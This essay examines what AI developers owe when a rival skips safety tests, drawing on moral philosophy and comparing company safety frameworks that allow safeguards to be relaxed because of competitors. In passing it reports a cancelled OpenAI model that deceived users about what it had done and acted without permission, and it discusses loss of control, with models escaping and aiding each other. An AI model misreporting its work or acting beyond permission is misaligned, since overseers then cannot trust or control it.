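In *Putting Fairness in Its Place*, Anja Karnein separates what the two adults owe each other from what they owe the child. The adult who walks away treats the other adult unfairly, but this does not weaken the child's claim to rescue. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, largely agrees, and argues that walking away wrongs both the child and the person who has to step in. On this view, the unfairness counts against the shirker, who may owe the rescuer compensation. *Stepping in for the Polluters?*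 (2011) makes a similar argument about climate change, defending a duty to step in while granting that the duty is unfair.

This seems right about who has wronged whom, but in practice a claim for compensation is worth little if nobody can collect it. A developer that spends $15 million offsetting a rival's carelessness can't make the rival repay it.

Zofia Stemplowska defends a duty to take up the slack, but only when the people in danger are in dire need and the cost to the helper is reasonable. She leaves open how much is reasonable, which makes it hard for a company to set a budget. A series of rescues can also become very expensive even if each one costs little.

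The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a more damaging objection to a duty to make up for what others fail to do. He argued that someone tempted to shirk will be more tempted if he knows that people with "tenderer consciences" will cover the difference. Finley replies that the shirker has still done wrong, but concedes that this doesn't answer the objection if Cohen's point is about psychology.

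The worry is worse in business than at the pond, because a firm that skips its tests might also take customers from the firms that make up for its failure. In the earlier example of four firms, one that skips alone gains $16 million and each of its three rivals loses $10 million. Suppose the three rivals split the cost of $15 million worth of defences, which halve the expected loss from an accident. Each rival now loses $12 million, because it pays $5 million for the defences and its expected loss falls by only $3 million. The skipper's gain rises to $19 million, because the defences reduce its expected loss too. People outside the industry are also safer, which may well justify the expense even though it benefits the firm that caused the problem.

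### Six responses to a shortfall

In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, Caney (2016) begins with the fact that when some don't do their part, either the victims get less protection than they should or others do more than they should have to. He lists six ways of responding, all drawn from climate policy. The AI examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Response | What it might mean for AI developers |
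|---|---|
| Aim for a less ambitious target | Developers accept a higher level of risk than they had agreed |
| Have others take on extra responsibilities | Compliant firms pay for defences against misuse of the rival's model |
| Let some of the burden fall on third parties | A firm blocks more biology questions, which also hinders vaccine researchers |
| Let victims impose burdens on the non-compliers | People at risk publish the rival's confidential safety records |
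| Compromise other moral ideals | A firm that values open science stops publishing research that a careless rival could misuse |
| Change the incentives | Firms campaign for penalties |

Caney denies that any one of these is right for everyone. What an agent should do depends on what it already has compared with what it is entitled to, and on how much influence it has. He might ask a wealthy American to cut her emissions to make up for other people's, but he wouldn't ask a Bangladeshi villager. By that standard the largest developers should do a good deal. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and it can get a hearing from legislators that a small company can't.

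But the list doesn't rank the options, so a company could use it to justify whichever response suits it. Caney says the choice has to rest on a wider moral theory. He uses an egalitarian one and invites readers with a different theory to substitute their own. That is reasonable in a philosophy paper, but a profit-seeking firm can easily conclude that a cheaper response is the right one.

### Shares of a burden and duties not to harm

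Murphy's argument applies only to duties to help, which can be divided among people. The duty not to harm others applies in full to each person. If one adult leaves the pond, the other may or may not have to save a second child, but she still must not push another child in.

Many of a developer's agreed obligations are closer to this kind. When a developer tests its own model or guards the weights, it is controlling a danger from something it built and sells, whereas neither adult created the danger to the children. A rival's decision to skip its tests doesn't make the developer's model any safer, so the rival getting away with it is not a reason for the developer to stop testing.

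A better argument than fairness for doing less is that refusing to give dangerous help prevents less harm when anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. Some developers' policies allow weaker safeguards for roughly this reason. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much risk the compliant firm's model would add.

Funding general defences against AI misuse, by contrast, is a straightforward shared burden. Everyone benefits, no single developer has to fund all of it, and under a fair division each would presumably pay in proportion to its size or the risk it creates. So a firm can sensibly ask whether it has done its share, and Murphy, Miller and Stemplowska would give different answers.

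Slowing down the industry is harder to classify. A developer that delays a model because it is unsafe is avoiding harm. If it delays to give everyone's safety research time to catch up, it is contributing to a joint effort, which may achieve very little if the other firms carry on. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention, and set aside, a version of the pond case in which saving even one child takes all ten adults present. An industry slowdown could be like that, in which case compliant firms can't make up for a rival that carries on, and one firm's restraint is mainly useful as a signal. Caney thinks that everyone plausibly has a duty to signal a willingness to cooperate, a point he takes from the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith.

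### What slack can a developer take up?

A developer can reduce some of the danger from another company's model by paying for defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or detecting outbreaks early. It can also find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before hackers exploit them. An Anthropic executive told British MPs that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. But somebody has to write a repair for each flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Until then, attackers have a reason to steal the list of flaws.

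Sharing safety methods takes less effort. A firm could give a rival its test questions or explain how its filters work. This helps a rival that wants to comply but lacks the expertise. It helps much less with a rival that skipped the tests to launch sooner, because a lack of questions wasn't why it skipped them.

A compliant firm can't perform other duties for a rival. It can't guard the rival's weights, because it doesn't control the computers that store them or the staff who have access. It also can't test an unreleased model unless the rival lets it. Otherwise it has to wait until the model is released, when people are already using it. It can then examine the model much as any customer can, if the terms of use allow that, and it can download the weights of an open-weight model like DeepSeek's.

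A firm also can't make up for a rival's missing safety work by being more careful with its own models. Testing its own model twice might be a good idea, but it won't reveal what the rival's model can do.

Finley describes a case in which three children are drowning and a strong swimmer could save two as easily as a weaker one could save one. The strong swimmer does nothing. The weaker one manages, with tremendous effort, to save two, and the third child drowns. Finley holds that only the strong swimmer has wronged that child, because nobody can have a duty to do what they can't. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't wrong the victims of a theft from a rival's servers by failing to prevent it. It may still have a duty to warn people if it knows that the rival's security is poor.

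When a rival AI firm skips a test or security measure, the gap usually remains, so making up for it mostly means limiting the damage after the rival has created the risk.

### Two costly decisions that firms made alone

Developers sometimes make large sacrifices without waiting for their competitors. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks, in an essay that also called for new laws. Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and longest stage, from November to January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He denied that any particular incident had prompted the decision.

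Amodei called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. The article at one point describes the decision as a delay to the release, but Amodei announced a delay to pretraining, and a company can make up some of that time later in development. If the release also slips by six weeks, the delay postpones $420 million in revenue at the invented rate of $10 million a day used earlier.

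Anthropic could have had other reasons to start in January, such as a shortage of computers or an unfinished design, and only its staff would know. In the reported announcement, Amodei didn't say what result would count as satisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which might suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before.

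Two months earlier, in late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a flagship model less than a month old. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the remarks in his newsletter, thezvi.

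The company has since described the decision in different ways. An OpenAI executive told the British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't progressed enough on alignment, and he offered the cancellation as evidence that OpenAI was not in a race to the bottom. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as an ordinary business decision, saying that OpenAI wasn't releasing the model because it wouldn't have been good for users. These accounts are compatible, though refusing harmful requests differs from reporting honestly on finished work. Outsiders can't judge from them how bad the test results were, or whether OpenAI would have held back a model that was equally unsafe but more pleasant to use.

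OpenAI didn't write off the whole investment, because it hopes to train future models from the same base. Anthropic had a strong model on the market when it chose to wait. Mowshowitz had suggested in September that Anthropic hold back its larger models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up, arguing that a company with a clear lead was in a position to wait. The leading firm loses the least by holding back, and a developer struggling to catch up might not be able to do the same.

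Neither company said it was making up for a duty a rival had skipped. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its own tests, which is close to simply meeting a duty not to cause harm. Anthropic raised its own standard. Amodei also hoped for a slower industry, so the delay could count as a contribution to a joint effort, but it doesn't replace any test that another company left out. The two decisions show that firms will sometimes make considerable sacrifices alone, but they are weaker evidence on whether firms will do so to make up for a competitor's negligence.

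### The argument for seeking enforcement first

If taking up the slack is unfair, expensive and only partly effective, a compliant firm might do better to have someone make the rival comply. The argument runs as follows:

1. The extra burden belongs to the firm that skipped the duty.
2. Enforcement makes that firm carry it.
3. Enforcement costs less than having other firms make up the difference.
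4. Enforcement comes before the harm does.

Therefore, a compliant firm should seek enforcement before it takes up the slack.

Most of the philosophers above would accept that the burden belongs to the firm that shirks its duty, including those who think others must step in. This assumes that the rival had the duty in the first place, whether because it made a pledge, because the law requires it, or because anyone who builds such a model owes it to the public to test it.

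The rival might also object that its accuser has broken promises of its own. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a parallel case, in which states that refuse to admit refugees try to force other states to admit them. The coercing states look like hypocrites, and they may wrong the states they coerce. But the coerced states can't refuse on that ground, because they still have their own duty to the refugees. Similarly, a developer that has skipped its tests still owes them to the public, even if its accuser has broken promises too.

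Enforcement only partly shifts the burden back to the rival. An order to run the tests makes the rival pay for them and accept the delay. A fine usually goes to the government, so it doesn't compensate other firms for the sales they have lost or the defences they have bought. And if the rival has published its weights, an order to test them comes too late to keep a dangerous model private.

Whether enforcement is cheaper depends on how long it lasts. In the four-firm example, the tests cost the rival $10 million and remove $24 million of expected loss, whereas the defences cost $15 million and remove only half as much. But the campaign for enforcement costs $12 million and works half the time. For a single release, the expected cost of enforcement is $17 million ($12 million for the campaign plus half of the $10 million for the tests), compared with $15 million for defences that achieve the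 same expected reduction in harm.

Over two releases, enforcement costs $22 million on average, while defences that firms have to renew for each release cost $30 million for the same reduction. Enforcement is the better investment if the duty will matter for years. The compliant firms pay only for the campaign, and these figures leave out the regulator's own budget. Defences that keep working without renewal would narrow the gap.

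The premise about time is the most likely to fail. Suppose a serious accident with the rival's model has a 1% chance each month, and enforcement is a year away. The chance of at least one accident before then is about 11%. If defences halve the monthly risk, this falls to about 6%. Even a certain win in court at the end of the year would not change either figure.

A long wait is tolerable when the harm is small or reversible. If an untested chatbot gives bad advice about refunds, a court can order the company to pay its customers back. But nobody can undo the release of a pathogen or recover every copy of stolen weights. For harms like these, a penalty is useful only if the threat of it changes the rival's behaviour beforehand, and it is too late for that once the rival has launched its model.

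The conclusion is then wrong about what to do first, although the rival is still to blame and should still pay. The second child can't wait while the rescuer goes after the adult who left. When the danger is close and a firm can reduce it without taking on an unreasonable burden, the firm should act at once. It should also seek enforcement, because defences alone wouldn't stop the rival from doing the same thing with its next model.

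Defences and the campaign compete for money and staff. If the defences work, legislators may see no accident and conclude that there is no problem to solve. This is a political version of Cohen's worry about incentives. A firm can reduce that risk by saying publicly what it is spending and which missing safeguard made the spending necessary, as long as this doesn't help attackers find weaknesses.

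Compliant firms can do little to make up for a rival's poor security. They can prepare for the misuse of stolen weights, but only the company that holds the weights can prevent the theft, so it is worth pressing that company early, even if the pressure will probably take time to work.

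## May a firm weaken its own safeguards when a rival's are weaker?

A compliant firm keeps paying for its safeguards while it waits for someone to make its rival comply. Suppose the two firms' models are equally good at helping someone make a biological weapon. The compliant firm's filters block such requests, but the rival's model answers them, so anyone the firm turns away can go to the rival. The filters still cost money to run and sometimes block a vaccine researcher, but they may not be preventing much harm, so the firm might reasonably question whether to keep them.

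A rival's misconduct doesn't cancel a firm's own duty not to harm people. Someone can accept this and still argue that dropping the firm's filters would do no harm, because the same people would get the same help from the rival anyway. That is true only if the rival's model is at least as capable and has weaker safeguards, and the people who would misuse the firm's model are able and willing to use the rival's. Having a second unguarded model must also give them no extra help.

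The argument for doing so is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, and the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to comparing what an attacker could do with its model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. A careless competitor does not affect that comparison. If the baseline instead includes competitors' current models, a firm's measured risk falls whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model, even though the firm's own model has not changed.

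*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out how unusual the second kind of comparison is. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to relax the rules because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does have a comparative principle, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

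### What the companies' policies allow

Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader clause, which it kept in 2025. The new clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because the risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

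The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter conditions for lowering safeguards but includes no promise to lobby in return. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

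OpenAI also takes rivals into account less conspicuously. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about competitors' safeguards. OpenAI applies the conditions above to formal changes in its requirements, but not to this routine judgement.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a related idea. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1, the latest listed on its website in July) says some safety measures are effective for society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. The framework also lets staff consider other public models when deciding whether a model that could help with weapons or hacking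 is safe enough to release. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind assumes that its own release probably adds little risk. On security, it can be enough for Google DeepMind to match the protection other firms give similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of other firms.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this definition would put two equally dangerous models on the market below the threshold, because an attacker who couldn't use one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition. Microsoft and Amazon also mentioned existing models or tools as a baseline. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks, including these three, had some version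 of this comparison.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic restructured its policy around the problem of careless competitors. Many readers had understood the old policy as a promise to pause whenever the company couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing filters, access controls and security. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation to the industry.

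According to Williams and Freund's later GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors were lax. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new policy may be firmer on the safeguards Anthropic already has, because the company plans to keep them regardless of what its rivals do, but it is much looser on those that more powerful models will need.

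Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An appendix sets out commitments for three situations that depend on competitors. Two of these situations concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table isn't in the appendix, but follows from what the other rows leave out.

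| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
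| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

A compliant firm with a careless rival is in the last row of the table. One careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic there, even if all the others have excellent safeguards. A lack of evidence about competitors' safeguards also puts it there, and Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about them to tell which situation it is in.

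Anthropic accepts some duties in that case. It writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require it. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because other firms' models pose the danger anyway, it must report how its safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. These duties make it harder to go ahead quietly, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop. The 2025 policy promised a significant investment in lobbying, but this clause only requires Anthropic to report whatever lobbying it did.

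Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one firm might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. RAND, a US research organisation, had concluded that nobody could currently secure systems against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions.

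Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, has also argued that the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, so they were under pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think this had led to unreasonable decisions. He also doubts that a pause would persuade anybody in the current climate, because some competitors would see it as an opportunity and Anthropic would look alarmist while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. Karnofsky doesn't rule out a pause, but he objects to promising one before knowing the circumstances.

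Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Still, they thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation, and keeping it might have pushed governments to act. They added that if no firm can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for strong regulation.

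Karnofsky's point about honesty is a good criticism of fixed thresholds, since a firm that must stop at a threshold has a reason to understate what its model can do. But allowing a firm to go ahead because its competitors are worse gives it a reason to exaggerate their models' abilities and play down their safeguards. Requiring the board and the trust to approve the comparison should help, although much of the evidence they see will come from the firm's own staff.

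### Judging a competitor's model

Even an honest firm would find the comparison difficult. Williams and colleagues set out what the firm would have to establish before lowering any safeguard, starting with how capable the rival's model is.

Developers find it hard to judge whether even their own models need stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model definitely needed them. For a competitor's model, a firm may have only the published scores, which may come from different tests or overstate the model's abilities. A firm that overestimates the other model will think the danger already exists, when releasing its own model without safeguards would create it. Developers can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But they usually can't test a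 model that a rival hasn't released, and Anthropic's 2025 clause could apply when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold.

The firm also has to show that the other model's safeguards are weaker. An outside tester can find out whether a chatbot refuses a question, but much less easily whether the company reviews suspicious conversations and closes the accounts behind them, which may stop an attacker just as well as a refusal. Companies keep some of these measures secret for security reasons. Different methods of training and filtering can also work equally well, and Williams and colleagues doubt that developers have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. A competitor assessing Grok 4's filters in July 2025 would have had no official account of them, because xAI published its report six weeks after the launch.

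If a firm misjudges a rival's safeguards, it may lower its own below the rival's. OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI can only follow the rule if it knows how strong the rival's safeguards are.

Finally, the firm has to show that total risk would not rise by a meaningful amount, but neither OpenAI's "meaningfully" nor the "small" increase in Anthropic's old policy comes with a number. The chance of making at least one error also grows with each judgement. Suppose a firm has an 80% chance of being right about each of three things: the rival's capability, the rival's safeguards and the effect on total risk. If the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. The errors are probably biased too, because a firm under commercial pressure will more readily believe whatever saves it money.

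### Would total risk stay the same?

Suppose the rival's model really is as capable as the firm's and has weaker safeguards. Each year 100 people ask the firm's model for help with a weapon, and its filters stop them all. Fifty of them then get help from the rival's model. The other 50 give up because they don't know that the rival's model would help or can't get it to work. The firm's filters therefore still stop half of the attackers, and removing them would double the number who get help. The argument for removing the filters holds only if nearly everyone they stop would get help from the rival's model instead.

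Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about the rival's model. Someone planning an attack may try a famous chatbot and never hear of a less well-known model with weaker safeguards. The excuse is therefore weakest for the developers with the best-known products. The promises to be open also have an awkward side effect, because when a firm announces that it is lowering its safeguards in response to a rival that has hardly any, it tells attackers about both models.

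They think attackers can probably switch models easily in most cases, but some models are harder to use. An attacker moving from an ordinary chatbot to an open-weight model may need powerful computers and the skill to run the model.

Even an attacker who has already switched may gain from a second model. Two models that are equally capable overall can have different strengths. One might be better at planning laboratory work, and the other at writing software to control the equipment. Williams and colleagues think a second unguarded model would probably give attackers some extra benefit, and cite research by Jones and colleagues (2024) on the misuse of models in combination.

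The case for weakening a safeguard is strongest when the safeguard protects model weights from theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little dangerous capability by stealing the firm's weights. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let firms compare themselves with open-weight models when deciding on security, though it is less clear whether they may do so for other safeguards. However, a firm at the frontier will often have a more capable model than any that people can download, and then the argument does not apply.

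A rival's weaker safeguards don't justify a firm weakening its own safeguards against accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users exposed. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, and one with strong safeguards to one in five million. If a firm with 100 million users drops its safeguards, the number of its users who get dangerous advice rises from 20 to 100, regardless of how many people the rival's chatbot misadvises.

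The argument also fails for loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of this, where the second could double the probability. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss of control is 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). It would be lower if the models tended to fail together for the same reason. If two models escaped and helped each other, the harm could also be worse than from either alone.

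Now suppose the firm's safeguards keep its own risk at 0.1% while its rival's is 1%. The combined risk is about 1.1%. Dropping the safeguards raises the firm's own risk to 1% and the combined risk to 1.99%. The safeguards therefore remove about 0.9 percentage points of risk, almost exactly what they would remove if the rival didn't exist. Google DeepMind's framework seems to reflect this difference. It lists competitors' safeguards among the considerations for releasing a model that could help with weapons or hacking, but not among those for models that could automate AI research, though neither list is presented as complete.

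### Small reductions and lost influence

A firm might pass all these tests and still contribute to a serious decline in safety. If six developers each make one change that raises total risk by 10%, the total rises by 77%. If each makes two such changes, it more than triples. Every developer can truthfully call its own change small, because it measures the change against a world that the others have already made more dangerous. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Measuring every change against the level of risk on one fixed date would make the build-up visible, though some authority would still have to decide when the total had become too high.

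The decline could also be sudden, if one firm drops its safeguards and the rest quickly follow to avoid losing business. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this but not prevent it, because a firm that keeps slightly better safeguards than the worst developer will still have poor ones if that developer has none.

There is some evidence that permissions of this kind spread. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024. By the end of April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that referred to other models or tools, or to what other developers did. Four leading developers then weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The companies may have been copying one another or responding separately to the same commercial pressure. Either way, this is evidence that firms loosened their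 promises, not that they removed working safeguards.

The best reply is that a careful firm will have little influence over others if it falls too far behind. Anthropic supports this with its own history. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents. Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks provided a foundation for those laws. But the timing doesn't show how much of this Anthropic caused. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and in the same month as the Seoul summit, so it may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic.

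Anthropic's history also offers some evidence against its conclusion. Competitors imitated its strict policy and can imitate a looser one, which is one of Williams and Freund's worries. Anthropic also hadn't obtained the federal action it wanted, despite being among the leading developers. In February 2026, it acknowledged that safety discussions had yet to gain real traction in Washington.

Anthropic does not estimate how much influence a firm would lose by falling a month or a year behind, but the size of the sacrifice must matter. Fear of losing influence is a fairly strong reason not to stop for years in pursuit of security that may be unattainable, but a poor reason to remove filters a firm already runs. Anthropic says it was able to introduce its own filters at reasonable cost.

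### When everyone is doing it

The ethicist Ronald Green argued in *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* (1991) that pointing to what others do can be a good excuse under certain conditions. For AI safeguards, a sensible test along these lines would consider whether competitors' safeguards really are weaker, how much a firm would lose by keeping its own, how much harm it would add by weakening them, and whether its choice would affect what others do.

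Often only one rival is careless while several others are careful, so carelessness isn't the normal practice. A firm that weakens its own safeguards in response helps to make it normal. Other firms may then copy that firm, much as players in the laboratory race seemed to copy their opponents. Carelessness may be more common in protecting model weights, but most firms disclose too little about their security for a competitor to be sure.

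The excuse is also dangerous when every firm can use it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even if it had protected him, because the other four didn't. If this were a defence, nobody would be responsible for his death. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable. An AI developer could face a similar claim, and its position might be worse if it had removed a safeguard it once used, because it could no longer argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

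On a test like this, a firm could probably justify relaxing the protection of its weights, as far as dangerous misuse is concerned, once people can freely download an equally capable model. It could also justify refusing an indefinite pause while a close rival carries on, especially if it openly says the risk is too high and campaigns for a rule binding both firms. It couldn't justify removing the filters from a popular chatbot because one competitor has none, or weakening its controls on a model that might act against its developer's intentions.

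The argument also could not justify skipping the firm's safety tests, because it depends on the firm's model being no more dangerous than one already available. A firm that hasn't tested its model doesn't know whether that is true.

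## What can compliant firms do without the government?

Without help from officials, a compliant firm can keep its own safeguards and also press its rival to comply. Its options range from sending a private email to cutting off the rival's access to computers. Harsher measures need better evidence and, in the United States, carry more legal risk.

In the example of four firms that share a duty to test, each firm earns $16 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the others do. If a firm cares only about profit, a private measure has to cost it more than $16 million to change its decision. A firm that misread its duty, or didn't know how to run the tests, may need much less persuasion.

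### Asking, criticising and pledging

The mildest step is to ask the rival privately whether it ran the tests. A firm can do this on suspicion alone, because the rival may have run them without publishing the results. But a rival loses nothing by ignoring the question, so asking probably won't sway one that skipped the tests on purpose. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, puts pressure on those companies by adding a deadline to its private warnings. It normally publishes a flaw after 90 days if the company hasn't fixed it. A developer could set a similar deadline for a rival's missing safety report.

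Firms that publicly criticise a rival need evidence that the rival cannot credibly deny. The researchers who criticised the launch of Grok 4 could show that xAI had not published a safety report, but they could not show that it had run no safety tests. xAI later published a report. The criticism may have led it to publish sooner, or it may have already planned to publish then.

The damage criticism does to the rival depends mainly on its customers. Few people read a safety report before they subscribe to a chatbot, but a bank or a government department might ask about one before it signs a large contract. Criticism can also hurt the critic. The public may suspect its motives, and the rival may sue if the accusation is false. Some people will conclude that all AI companies, including the critic, are careless.

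A firm can also make a pledge and challenge its rivals to match it. In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers take in independent evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, these evaluators would have continuing, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but the newsletter does not list xAI among the companies that made this promise.

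A matching pledge has little direct effect on a rival and mostly makes a refusal easy to notice. The embedded evaluators could matter more, because they could find out what competitors can't, such as whether a firm tested a model before launch or is protecting its weights properly.

In the four-firm example, whether the threat that rivals will stop complying too deters a firm from skipping depends heavily on how quickly those rivals notice. If they notice within a year, the threat deters a firm that values next year's money at more than 53% of this year's. That figure rises to 73% if they take two years to notice and 85% if they take four. (The condition is *dⁿ* > 16/30, where *d* is the value of next year's money as a share of this year's, and *n* is the number of years before the rivals notice.) A developer that expects the race to be over in a few years may not value later profits that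 highly.

The evaluators can speed up detection only if someone outside the company hears what they find. A developer has good reasons to make them sign a confidentiality agreement, since they will see its trade secrets and security weaknesses. But if they report only to its managers, competitors won't learn whether it is keeping its promises. The White House accord has a similar problem, because the external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A short public statement of whether a firm has carried out each agreed test would mostly solve this problem without revealing how the tests work.

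### Peer review and the planned standards authority

Competitors can also inspect each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more likely than its own to cooperate with simulated misuse.

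The exercise was useful, and somewhat embarrassing for both companies. But they tested models that were already on sale, so it couldn't show what either company had done before launch. It also depended on consent, and a firm that has skipped its tests can refuse to let a competitor run them.

An industry body can make inspection a condition of membership. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

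Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define how the developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, which could settle many of the disputes over wording that make it hard to tell whether a firm has skipped a duty. The working group hasn't agreed on whether the authority should test models itself, but some members want it to because they think the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

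The founders modeled the Standards Authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they have not set out the Authority's enforcement powers. FINRA's power comes from the law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually puts a brokerage out of business.

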